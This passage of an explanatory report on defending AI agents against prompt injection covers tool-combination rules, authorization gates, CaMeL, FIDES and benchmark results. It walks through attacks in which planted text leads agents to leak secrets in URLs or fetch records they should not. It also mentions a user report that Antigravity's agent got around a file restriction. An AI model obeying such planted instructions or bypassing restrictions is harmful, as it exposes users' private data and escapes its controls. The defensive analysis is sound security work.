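Google has repaired other flaws in Antigravity. According to CyberScoop, Google patched one on 28 February 2026, less than two months after the security company Pillar Security reported it, and paid a bounty. But in June, Odson and Morris still got Antigravity to read a secret through the terminal and leak it in an image URL (*Faking the Pipeline*, 2026). Their test favoured the attacker, since the user told the agent to follow the instructions on the hostile page. It isn't clear whether Google has since closed these routes.

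### Rules about combinations of tools

If the harm comes from a sequence of permitted calls, a developer can try to prevent it by never giving one agent all the tools the sequence requires. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three features that are dangerous together:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content;
- a way to communicate externally that could carry stolen data.

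Comet had all three when it read the invitation. So did Antigravity, despite the limits on its file tool and its browser.

Willison wrote the rule mainly for people who combine tools themselves, which MCP makes easy. He argues that a company can fix a leak in its own product but can't protect someone who connects a mail reader from one source to a web tool from another. He also distrusts products that claim to detect 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying until an attack gets through.

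In October 2025, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned this idea into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse planted instructions, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy input;
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three shouldn't work autonomously. A person, or some other reliable check, has to supervise it.

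The rule can be written as a condition on the set of tools. If L(t) is the set of properties that tool t gives the agent, a session with tools t₁ to tₙ may run unsupervised only if

|L(t₁) ∪ … ∪ L(tₙ)| ≤ 2.

| Tools in Mara's session | A | B | C | Unsupervised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail reader | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Web fetcher | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mail reader and web fetcher | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
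| Reader for her own notes, and web fetcher | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reader for her own notes, and a tool that sends email | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The two tools in the third row are each acceptable alone, but not together.

Property C in Meta's rule is broader than the last part of Willison's trifecta. When the printer supplier's email gets Mara's agent to approve his invoice, no private data has to leave the system, so the trifecta doesn't describe the attack well. Meta's rule covers it, because the agent reads a stranger's text, has access to a sensitive system and changes something there.

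In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison liked the rule but objected to a diagram that marked the combination of A and C as safe. An agent without private data can still do damage if it follows a stranger's instructions and can change things, for example by posting fraudulent links on a public forum. An agent with only A and B can also give its user a false summary. Meta claims only that the rule avoids the most serious consequences of prompt injection and lists misinformation among the less serious ones that remain.

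### What these rules forbid

The third row of the table rules out Mara's request for the library's opening hours, unless she supervises the agent. Her mail is private, strangers can write to her, and opening the newsletter's link sends a request to an outside server. For the same reason, the row rules out an assistant that answers strangers' emails using information from the rest of the inbox, and a coding agent that reads web documentation, works on confidential code and can use the network.

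The abilities to read local files and send data out are among the main reasons people want agents. Bowley argues in *Does the “lethal trifecta” kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents* that few people appreciate how much the trifecta restricts what agents can do. Meta acknowledges that some popular uses will be hard to fit within its rule, such as background jobs where stopping for approval is disruptive or ineffective.

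People are also tempted to remove restrictions that get in their way. In *“Agent Non-Workspace File Access” needed for the agent to work*, a post on a Google forum, an Antigravity user complains that the agent couldn't open his own project's files. He says he felt forced to give it access to everything on his computer, and that in one conversation the agent got around the restriction anyway. This is a single, unverified report.

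### Keeping the task and narrowing a property

Meta's main answer to the loss of function is that a developer can restrict a property without giving up the task. In its example, a travel assistant searches the web and has access to the user's private details. The assistant may open only URLs that trusted sources returned, never ones it composed, and a person must confirm every booking. Similarly, an email assistant could send messages only to approved recipients, or read only messages from trusted senders.

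Limiting an assistant to certain sites, senders or recipients can work well for fixed tasks. For Mara's library request, an assistant could open links only on the library's own site. But whoever sets the limit has to know in advance which ones the user will need. Someone applying for jobs needs to receive interview invitations from strangers, so a limit on senders wouldn't suit them.

Meta also suggests changing an agent's properties during a session. The agent could research printers on the web with properties A and C, then lose its outside connection before it opens Mara's confidential budget. Planted text from the web may still influence it, but it can no longer send the budget anywhere. The connection has to stay off for the rest of the session because the budget stays in the context. If Mara then wants a current price from a shop's website, she needs to start a new session.

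Starting a new session clears the agent's context but not its saved notes or files, which may contain an attacker's instructions. ZombieAgent left an instruction in ChatGPT's memory that affected later conversations, and a file written during the web research could affect the next session in the same way. Developers would have to treat anything the agent saved as untrusted input to that session, a requirement that isn't explicit in Meta's short description.

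### Approval by a person or by software

Asking for approval lets an agent keep all three properties, but it works only if the person understands the request and pays attention. In Odson and Morris's test, Antigravity asked the user to approve a "visual debug token" without showing the command or the destination, and the user agreed. Odson and Morris conclude that an approval request should show the actual command and address instead of the model's description of them.

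Users may approve a dangerous action even when the request is clear. Willison reports a study that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which 1,053 paid testers were each asked to approve an obviously dangerous command partway through a session. Only 13.6% refused. They may have been less careful than people protecting their own computers, but the rate is so low that routine approval can't be the main defence.

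Anthropic used the study to support auto mode, a setting in its coding agent Claude Code that uses automatic checks instead of constantly asking the user. Anthropic says auto mode would have blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. In the commissioned injection test mentioned earlier, none of 720 attempts succeeded against the newest Claude models in this mode.

Willison agrees that auto mode is better than frequent approvals, but he wants more independent evidence. He describes a software package with instructions for the agent to run a second program before testing. That program secretly sends out all the data it can find. Willison doubts that auto mode could stop the attack, because running the program looks like a normal step to both the agent and any automatic check. He prefers to keep harmful tools and valuable data away from the agent. For coding agents, he recommends test-account credentials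 with strict spending limits, so that an attacker who steals them gains little.

He also thinks outside communication is usually the easiest of the three parts to remove without making an agent much less useful. OpenAI offers this as an option called Lockdown Mode, which became available to personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026. It limits the network requests that could carry data to an attacker, but planted text can still reach the model and distort its answers. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of security, says the mode is not meant for everyone because it makes ChatGPT less useful, and recommends it for people at higher risk. A journalist with confidential sources might accept the loss of usefulness. Mara would probably leave the mode off, since she uses her assistant for errands such as finding the library's opening hours.

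## Designs that control where a tool's arguments come from

Lockdown Mode and Meta's Rule of Two limit an attacker by taking abilities away from the agent. A developer can instead let the agent keep its tools and check, before each call runs, whether to permit that call with those arguments for that user. Popular agent frameworks don't do this by default.

### What common frameworks check

Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public source code of LlamaIndex, LangChain and its companion LangGraph, and a toolkit that connects agents to the payment company Stripe. The audit followed a tool call from when the model emits it to when the tool runs.

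LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit all let a developer choose which tools the model can call. Mellafe Zuvic calls this capability gating, though it has little to do with Hardy's capabilities. When the model calls a tool, LangChain looks it up by name, usually checks the arguments' types, and runs it. LlamaIndex does much the same. Stripe's toolkit has a list of permitted actions, and the developer can restrict the API key it uses, but within those limits it passes on whatever amount, customer or redirect address the model supplied. Nothing compares these values with a policy unless the developer adds that step.

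To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a tool that changes the account that receives a merchant's income, and a fixed tool call that named an attacker's account. LangChain made the change in a simulated system. A type check can't prevent this, because the attacker's account number has the same form as the merchant's. Mellafe Zuvic doesn't call this a vulnerability in the frameworks, since they leave checking the account to whoever builds the agent.

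*Delegation Without Trust* reports the same gap in LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen. MCP did somewhat better because its authorization rules tie each access token to one server, so a different server can't reuse it. The paper comes from VotalAI, which sells a product for this problem, but the paper acknowledges that none of the frameworks is presented as an authorization system.

Mellafe Zuvic's own remedy, ScopeGate, sits between the model and the tools. It allows a call only if all of these conditions hold:

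1. The policy lists the tool.
2. Every restricted argument has a value on its list, such as the merchant's own account.
3. Any payment is a valid amount below a ceiling.
4. Where the policy requires it, the call comes with a key that prevents accidental repeats.

ScopeGate refuses everything else, including calls that cause an error. It blocked all 48 prepared attacks. An attacking model that received the reason for each refusal made 29 unauthorised attempts in 40 rounds, and ScopeGate refused them all. In a separate small test, it allowed all ten harmless calls. An early version let through a payment whose amount was "not a number", because comparing that value with the ceiling always gives false.

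The policy must not come from the model, even indirectly, so somebody has to write it in advance. This works well for a merchant with one or two accounts, but less well for Mara, whose agent needs the payment site every day. Like any check on the values alone, ScopeGate would treat her own request to approve invoice 4471 the same as the supplier's planted request. Mellafe Zuvic defines authorization as also depending on the person and the session, but the published algorithm uses that information only to look for the key that prevents repeats.

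### Running the tool with the user's rights

One way to take the user into account is to give the tool only that user's permissions. Quarkslab showed the need for this with its medical assistant, whose tool retrieved patients' histories. The model supplied a patient's number, and the tool returned that patient's record to whoever was logged in.

Quarkslab first added a rule to the system prompt that limited the assistant to the current patient. This stopped a direct request for another patient's record, but the assistant still retrieved the record after reading a web page about a diabetes study. The page included a claim, hidden in a comment, that the analysis required that patient's history.

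The repaired tool compared the requested patient number with the identity in the user's login session, and the planted comment then failed even with the original, weaker prompt. Quarkslab also suggests a simpler version, in which the tool takes the patient's number from the session instead of from an argument. Removing the argument seems better wherever the tool needs only the user's own record, because the model then cannot supply a wrong number.

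A service with many users should do this anyway, because it limits a successful attack to one person's data, but it doesn't protect that person. If the hidden comment asks for the current patient's own history, the session check passes, because patients may read their own records. If the assistant can also open web pages, it can then send the history to the attacker inside a URL. Copilot in EchoLeak and Comet in Zenity Labs' attack likewise took data that the user was entitled to see.

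A developer can go further and give the agent fewer permissions than its user has. *Delegation Without Trust* describes a broker that issues each sub-agent a token for its part of the task. In 2,000 simulated scenarios, a hijacked sub-agent could perform an average of 1.5 actions, compared with all 8,100 when it inherited the main agent's credential. The average was low largely because the simulated tasks needed only that many actions. In real use, such a broker has the same problem as Gallo's test, because permission to open links from Mara's mail also covers hostile links.

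The check therefore also needs a record of where content came from, which Surapani and colleagues recommend. CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2025, keeps such a record.

### CaMeL: writing the program before reading the email

CaMeL builds on the dual LLM pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023. In that pattern, a privileged model receives the user's request and selects which tools to call. A quarantined model processes untrusted text but has no tools, and the privileged model never receives its output.

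Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains a flaw that Debenedetti and colleagues found in his dual-LLM pattern. If a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and Bob's address is in some meeting notes, the quarantined model has to find the address there. Text planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model's plan stays the same, but the document goes to the attacker.

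CaMeL therefore controls the data as well as the plan. The privileged model writes its plan as a program, and ordinary code tracks every value in that program. For Mara's request about the library, the program might look like this, adapted from one of Willison's examples:

```python
newsletter = latest_email(sender="Town library")
link = ask_quarantined("Find the opening hours link", newsletter)
page = fetch(link)
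hours = ask_quarantined("Find this week's hours", page)
show(hours)
```

The URL passes through CaMeL as follows:

1. The privileged model reads Mara's request and writes the program in a restricted version of Python. It hasn't seen any of her mail.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the first line and gets the newsletter from the mail tool. It labels the newsletter with its source and with the people who may read it.
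3. The interpreter gives the newsletter to the quarantined model, which returns a link. The interpreter stores the link as a variable and labels it as derived from the newsletter.
4. Before it calls the fetch tool, the interpreter runs a policy. This is a Python function that receives the tool's name, the arguments and their labels, and returns a decision with a reason.
5. If the policy allows the call, the interpreter fetches the page. Only the quarantined model reads it, and Mara receives the hours.

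Debenedetti and colleagues call the labels capabilities, but unlike Hardy's capabilities they describe a value instead of granting access to something.

The interpreter labels the quarantined model's whole answer according to the text that went in, so it doesn't have to track what happens inside the model. In CaMeL, the untrusted label stays on the values that came from the newsletter, whereas in an ordinary agent it would soon cover the whole context.

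This separates the cases that a check on the URL or invoice number could not tell apart.

| Mara's request | Calls to the payment site or web in the program | Where the argument comes from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise my inbox | None | No argument | The supplier's planted request fails |
| Approve invoice 4471 | Approve an invoice | Mara's request | Allowed |
| Approve the invoices in my inbox | Approve each invoice found | The suppliers' emails | The policy decides |
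| Find the library's hours in its newsletter | Fetch a link | The newsletter | The policy decides |

The supplier's email can't add an approval to a program that asks only for a summary, but it can make the summary false, because the quarantined model reads the email. In the last two rows, the sender controls an argument that the program needs, so the outcome depends on the policy.

The privileged model can write branches into the program for situations it foresees, but it can't read an unexpected email and make a new plan. It also needs the format of a tool's results in advance, which many tool descriptions omit because an ordinary agent can look at the result. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents, reports that adding these formats was necessary for reasonable performance and describes this as a modest job that a developer does once for each set of tools.

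Planning in advance is harder when an agent operates a computer through its screen. According to *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), the average program for such tasks contained 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches for simulated office tasks.

### Checking the program before it runs

CaMeL applies its policy only when the program reaches a tool call, so it may read several emails and make many model calls before the interpreter refuses a later step.

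Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, add a check before anything runs. Their software converts the program into a finite-state machine, a map of the steps it can take and the order in which they can follow one another. A program called a model checker then searches every path for a violation. For Mara's request, a strict rule in their notation would be

**AG**(call_fetch ⇒ url_trusted).

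**AG** means that the condition must hold at every point on every path, so the rule forbids any program that could fetch an untrusted URL. If the checker finds a path that breaks the rule, it returns that path as a counterexample, and the privileged model tries to repair the program.

Mara's program fails this rule before it opens any email, which avoids wasted work but doesn't get her the opening hours. Nikolaou and colleagues trust text that the privileged model writes into the program, so the model could make the program pass by writing in the library's address from memory, but that address might be wrong.

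The advance check can establish that the link will come from the newsletter, but not which website it will point to, so CaMeL still has to check the actual value when the program runs. The advance check also allows for a loop repeating any number of times, so it may reject some safe programs.

### FIDES: hiding text until the agent needs it

Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, lets the model plan one step at a time, as an ordinary agent does. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool or have a quarantined model process it, and the context keeps its trusted label.

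The model can also open the variable, which adds the text to the context and makes the context untrusted for the rest of the task. The policy then blocks actions such as payments. An agent using FIDES can therefore read an email and change its plan, which CaMeL doesn't allow, but the policy may block the new plan.

One compromise is to ask the quarantined model a yes or no question. If Mara asks the agent to schedule any meeting that her colleagues request by email, the quarantined model can report only whether there is such a request. The sender then controls at most one bit, which a policy may allow. The quarantined model can extract the meeting details separately and keep them in a variable. A hostile sender can still cause an unwanted meeting, but can't make the agent send a payment instead.

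FIDES guarantees that private data won't flow directly into a tool call when the policy forbids it. Someone who sees which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still learn something about that data, as in ZombieAgent. FIDES allows this leak because preventing it would block nearly every outside request after the agent has read anything private.

### Test results and what they cost

AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. Its attacks plant instructions in the data that the agent reads. Microsoft tested FIDES on AgentDojo with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, and compared it with a basic agent that puts everything it reads into one context. The completion rates below were measured without attacks and are plain averages over the four environments.

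| Agent | Policy checks | Tasks completed, GPT-4o | Tasks completed, o1 | Successful attacks, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Off | 84% | 84% | 152 |
| Basic | On | 42% | 44% | 0 |
| FIDES | Off | 61% | 78% | 21 |
| FIDES | On | 50% | 61% | 0 |

Policy checks alone halved the number of tasks that the basic agent completed. Hiding untrusted text recovered some of the lost tasks, particularly with o1, which handled the variables better. Both models are old, so a current model would probably fail fewer tasks because of confusion over variables. It would still fail those that the policy blocks on purpose. Many of the banking tasks, for example, ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, such as a bill to pay.

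The zeros make the protection look stronger than it is. Microsoft labelled a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, but nobody has a list of the fields attackers will use in a real mailbox. The count also leaves out attacks that the policies permitted or that only changed the text of an answer, such as an instruction to recommend a particular hotel.

For 21 of the 27 tools with a policy, including the one that sends money, the test checked whether the decision to call the tool was trusted but ignored the labels of the arguments. If a user asked the agent to pay a bill and the agent took the account number from a hidden variable, an attacker could presumably replace that number without breaking the policy. The paper also describes a stricter policy that requires trusted arguments, but that policy would have blocked more ordinary tasks.

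Willison quotes Debenedetti and colleagues' claim in the CaMeL paper that their approach "effectively solves" AgentDojo. An outside test suggests that this is truer of security than of usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026), a paper on a competing defence, ran CaMeL's published code on AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks (30%) and 195 of the 629 tasks under attack. SecureClaw completed 59 and 356, respectively.

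This comparison comes from a competitor that had to adapt CaMeL's code to the benchmark, so a careful installation might achieve more than 30%. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, who work on a successor to FIDES, put the loss from defences like FIDES and CaMeL at up to 30% on AgentDojo in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026).

Attackers can also change their methods, as they did against the trained models in the Gray Swan and OpenAI tests. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks instead of using a fixed set, found that few of them got past CaMeL. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty (2026) reports results consistent with fixed rules outside the model being harder to beat than detectors, but says they don't establish it. In theory, such rules should be harder to beat, because rewording an email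 doesn't change its label. An attacker would do better to look for data with the wrong label or a policy that allows too much.

### When the user asks for the link in an email

In her library request, Mara wants the agent to open a URL that somebody else wrote, so the argument has to come from untrusted text. The policy can block the call, require her approval, or allow it despite the risk.

Refusing every such link is safe, but it prevents the agent from doing what the user asked. The FIDES paper discusses a similar AgentDojo task, in which the user wants a password reset link from her inbox. FIDES failed to return the right link because it couldn't tell trusted senders from untrusted ones. The paper suggests a planner that accepts links only from trusted addresses and perhaps infers the valid domains from the request.

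For Mara, the policy could require that the newsletter came from the library's domain and that the link leads to the same domain. Mail servers can authenticate a sender's address, and the privileged model could supply the domain. The model might guess the domain wrongly, but an attacker couldn't influence the guess because the model has read only Mara's request. The rule would refuse a genuine link if the library uses a mailing company that routes links through the company's own site. It also wouldn't help if an attacker took over the library's account.

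Labels that record who may read a piece of data allow a more exact decision about leaks. In FIDES, if data d comes from several documents, only people who may read all of them may read d. The policy then lets the agent send d to a set of recipients R only if

R ⊆ readers(d).

Suppose Mara and the library may read the newsletter, and Mara and her bank may read a letter about her mortgage.

| What the quarantined model reads to find the link | Who may read the link | Request to the library's site |
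|---|---|---|
| The newsletter | Mara and the library | Allowed |
| The newsletter and the bank's letter | Mara | Refused |

In the first row, the model has seen only the newsletter, so it can't put Mara's other secrets into the URL. In the second, planted text could have made it add her mortgage details. The program should therefore select one email by its sender before it looks for a link, instead of giving the quarantined model the whole inbox. The same rule would have stopped ShadowLeak, where the URL contained a name and address from other emails. The rule requires the system to know which website belongs to which reader. Identifying the reader is easy for a colleague's email address but harder for a website.

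A URL that contains no secrets, such as the approval link for invoice 4471 or a link to an internal page, can still do harm. The fetch tool should therefore attach no credentials and refuse internal addresses when it opens a link from a stranger.

With those limits in place, the remaining risk seems reasonable to accept when looking up opening hours. The library may learn that Mara opened the link, and a hostile page could give her the wrong hours. The risk is much less acceptable for a payment, where the agent can only refuse or ask her.

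### Asking the user to approve a URL

The code editor Zed has a built-in agent that could once fetch a URL without asking the user. In *Require confirmation for fetch tool*, Irwin explains that he changed this because planted text could trick the agent into requesting a URL that contained private code or an API key from the conversation. He considered it easiest to require the user to look at each URL before the agent could fetch it.

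The change is only a few lines long. Zed shows the user the actual URL from the tool call instead of the model's description of it, as Odson and Morris recommend, and doesn't send the request until the user agrees. The model can't skip this step, because ordinary code enforces it.

Irwin was right to treat fetching as an action that may need approval, because requesting a page sends the URL to somebody else's server. Fetching looks like reading, and editors often exempt tools that only read. For example, according to Kolluri and colleagues, GitHub Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code makes read-only calls without asking and asks about the others.

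The URL often doesn't contain enough information for the user to judge it well, as some earlier cases show.

| URL in the approval request | What the user sees | What the user would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| ShadowLeak | An unfamiliar site and a string of characters | The string is an encoded name and address |
| ZombieAgent | A short, ordinary URL | The order of several such URLs spells out private data |
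| A redirect on a trusted site | A familiar domain | Where the site will send the request |
| Approval link for invoice 4471 | The employer's payment site | The supplier asked for the approval |

A careful programmer might reject the ShadowLeak URL, and would probably notice an API key in plain text, one of Irwin's main concerns. The other three would look normal even to an expert. Experts also make mistakes with suspicious messages. Willison mentions Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

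Frequent requests make careless approval more likely. A programmer whose agent reads documentation might be asked to approve dozens of URLs in an afternoon, nearly all harmless. Most testers in Anthropic's study approved even an obviously dangerous command. The study wasn't about URLs, but there's little reason to expect people to do better with an encoded address.

Debenedetti and colleagues also list user fatigue and the work of writing and maintaining policies among CaMeL's limitations. Willison worries about the policy work too. He says he still struggles with Amazon's cloud permission rules after two decades in application security, so expecting Mara to write good policies for her assistant would be optimistic.

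### Asking less often

Labels can reduce how often the agent asks a person for approval, because it needs to ask only about calls that the policy doesn't already allow. Kolluri and colleagues argue that tests of these defences don't measure this benefit. The tests count a task as failed if the policy blocks any step, and they compare the result with an undefended agent, even though in practice that agent would need a person to approve its important actions.

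They propose to measure the share of tasks that an agent completes with at most k approvals. For n tasks, this is

TCR@k = |{i : task i succeeds and vᵢ ≤ k}| / n,

where vᵢ is the number of calls in task i that break the policy and would need approval. TCR@0 covers tasks that need no approval, and a higher k shows how many more the agent can complete with some help.

Prudentia, an agent that builds on FIDES, gives the model information about the labels and policies so that the model can avoid steps that would need approval. On AgentDojo, Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without any approval and needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals overall.

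Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse untrusted text, which changes its label to trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls. However, a mistaken endorsement can do more harm than a mistaken approval of one call, because it covers everything in the email. If the email also contains an eleventh job in white text on a white background, the endorsement covers that job too. To notice it, the user would have to see the same text as the model, including anything the mail program hides.

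The measurements don't show whether people would notice this, because Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals in tasks without attacks and assumed the user would agree to every request.

For a single link, the interpreter could give the user better information than Zed does. It tracks which email the link came from, whose data the quarantined model had read, and whether Mara's request mentioned the action. A message saying that the link to approve the printer supplier's invoice came from the supplier's own email would give Mara a better reason to stop than seeing the URL of her employer's payment site.
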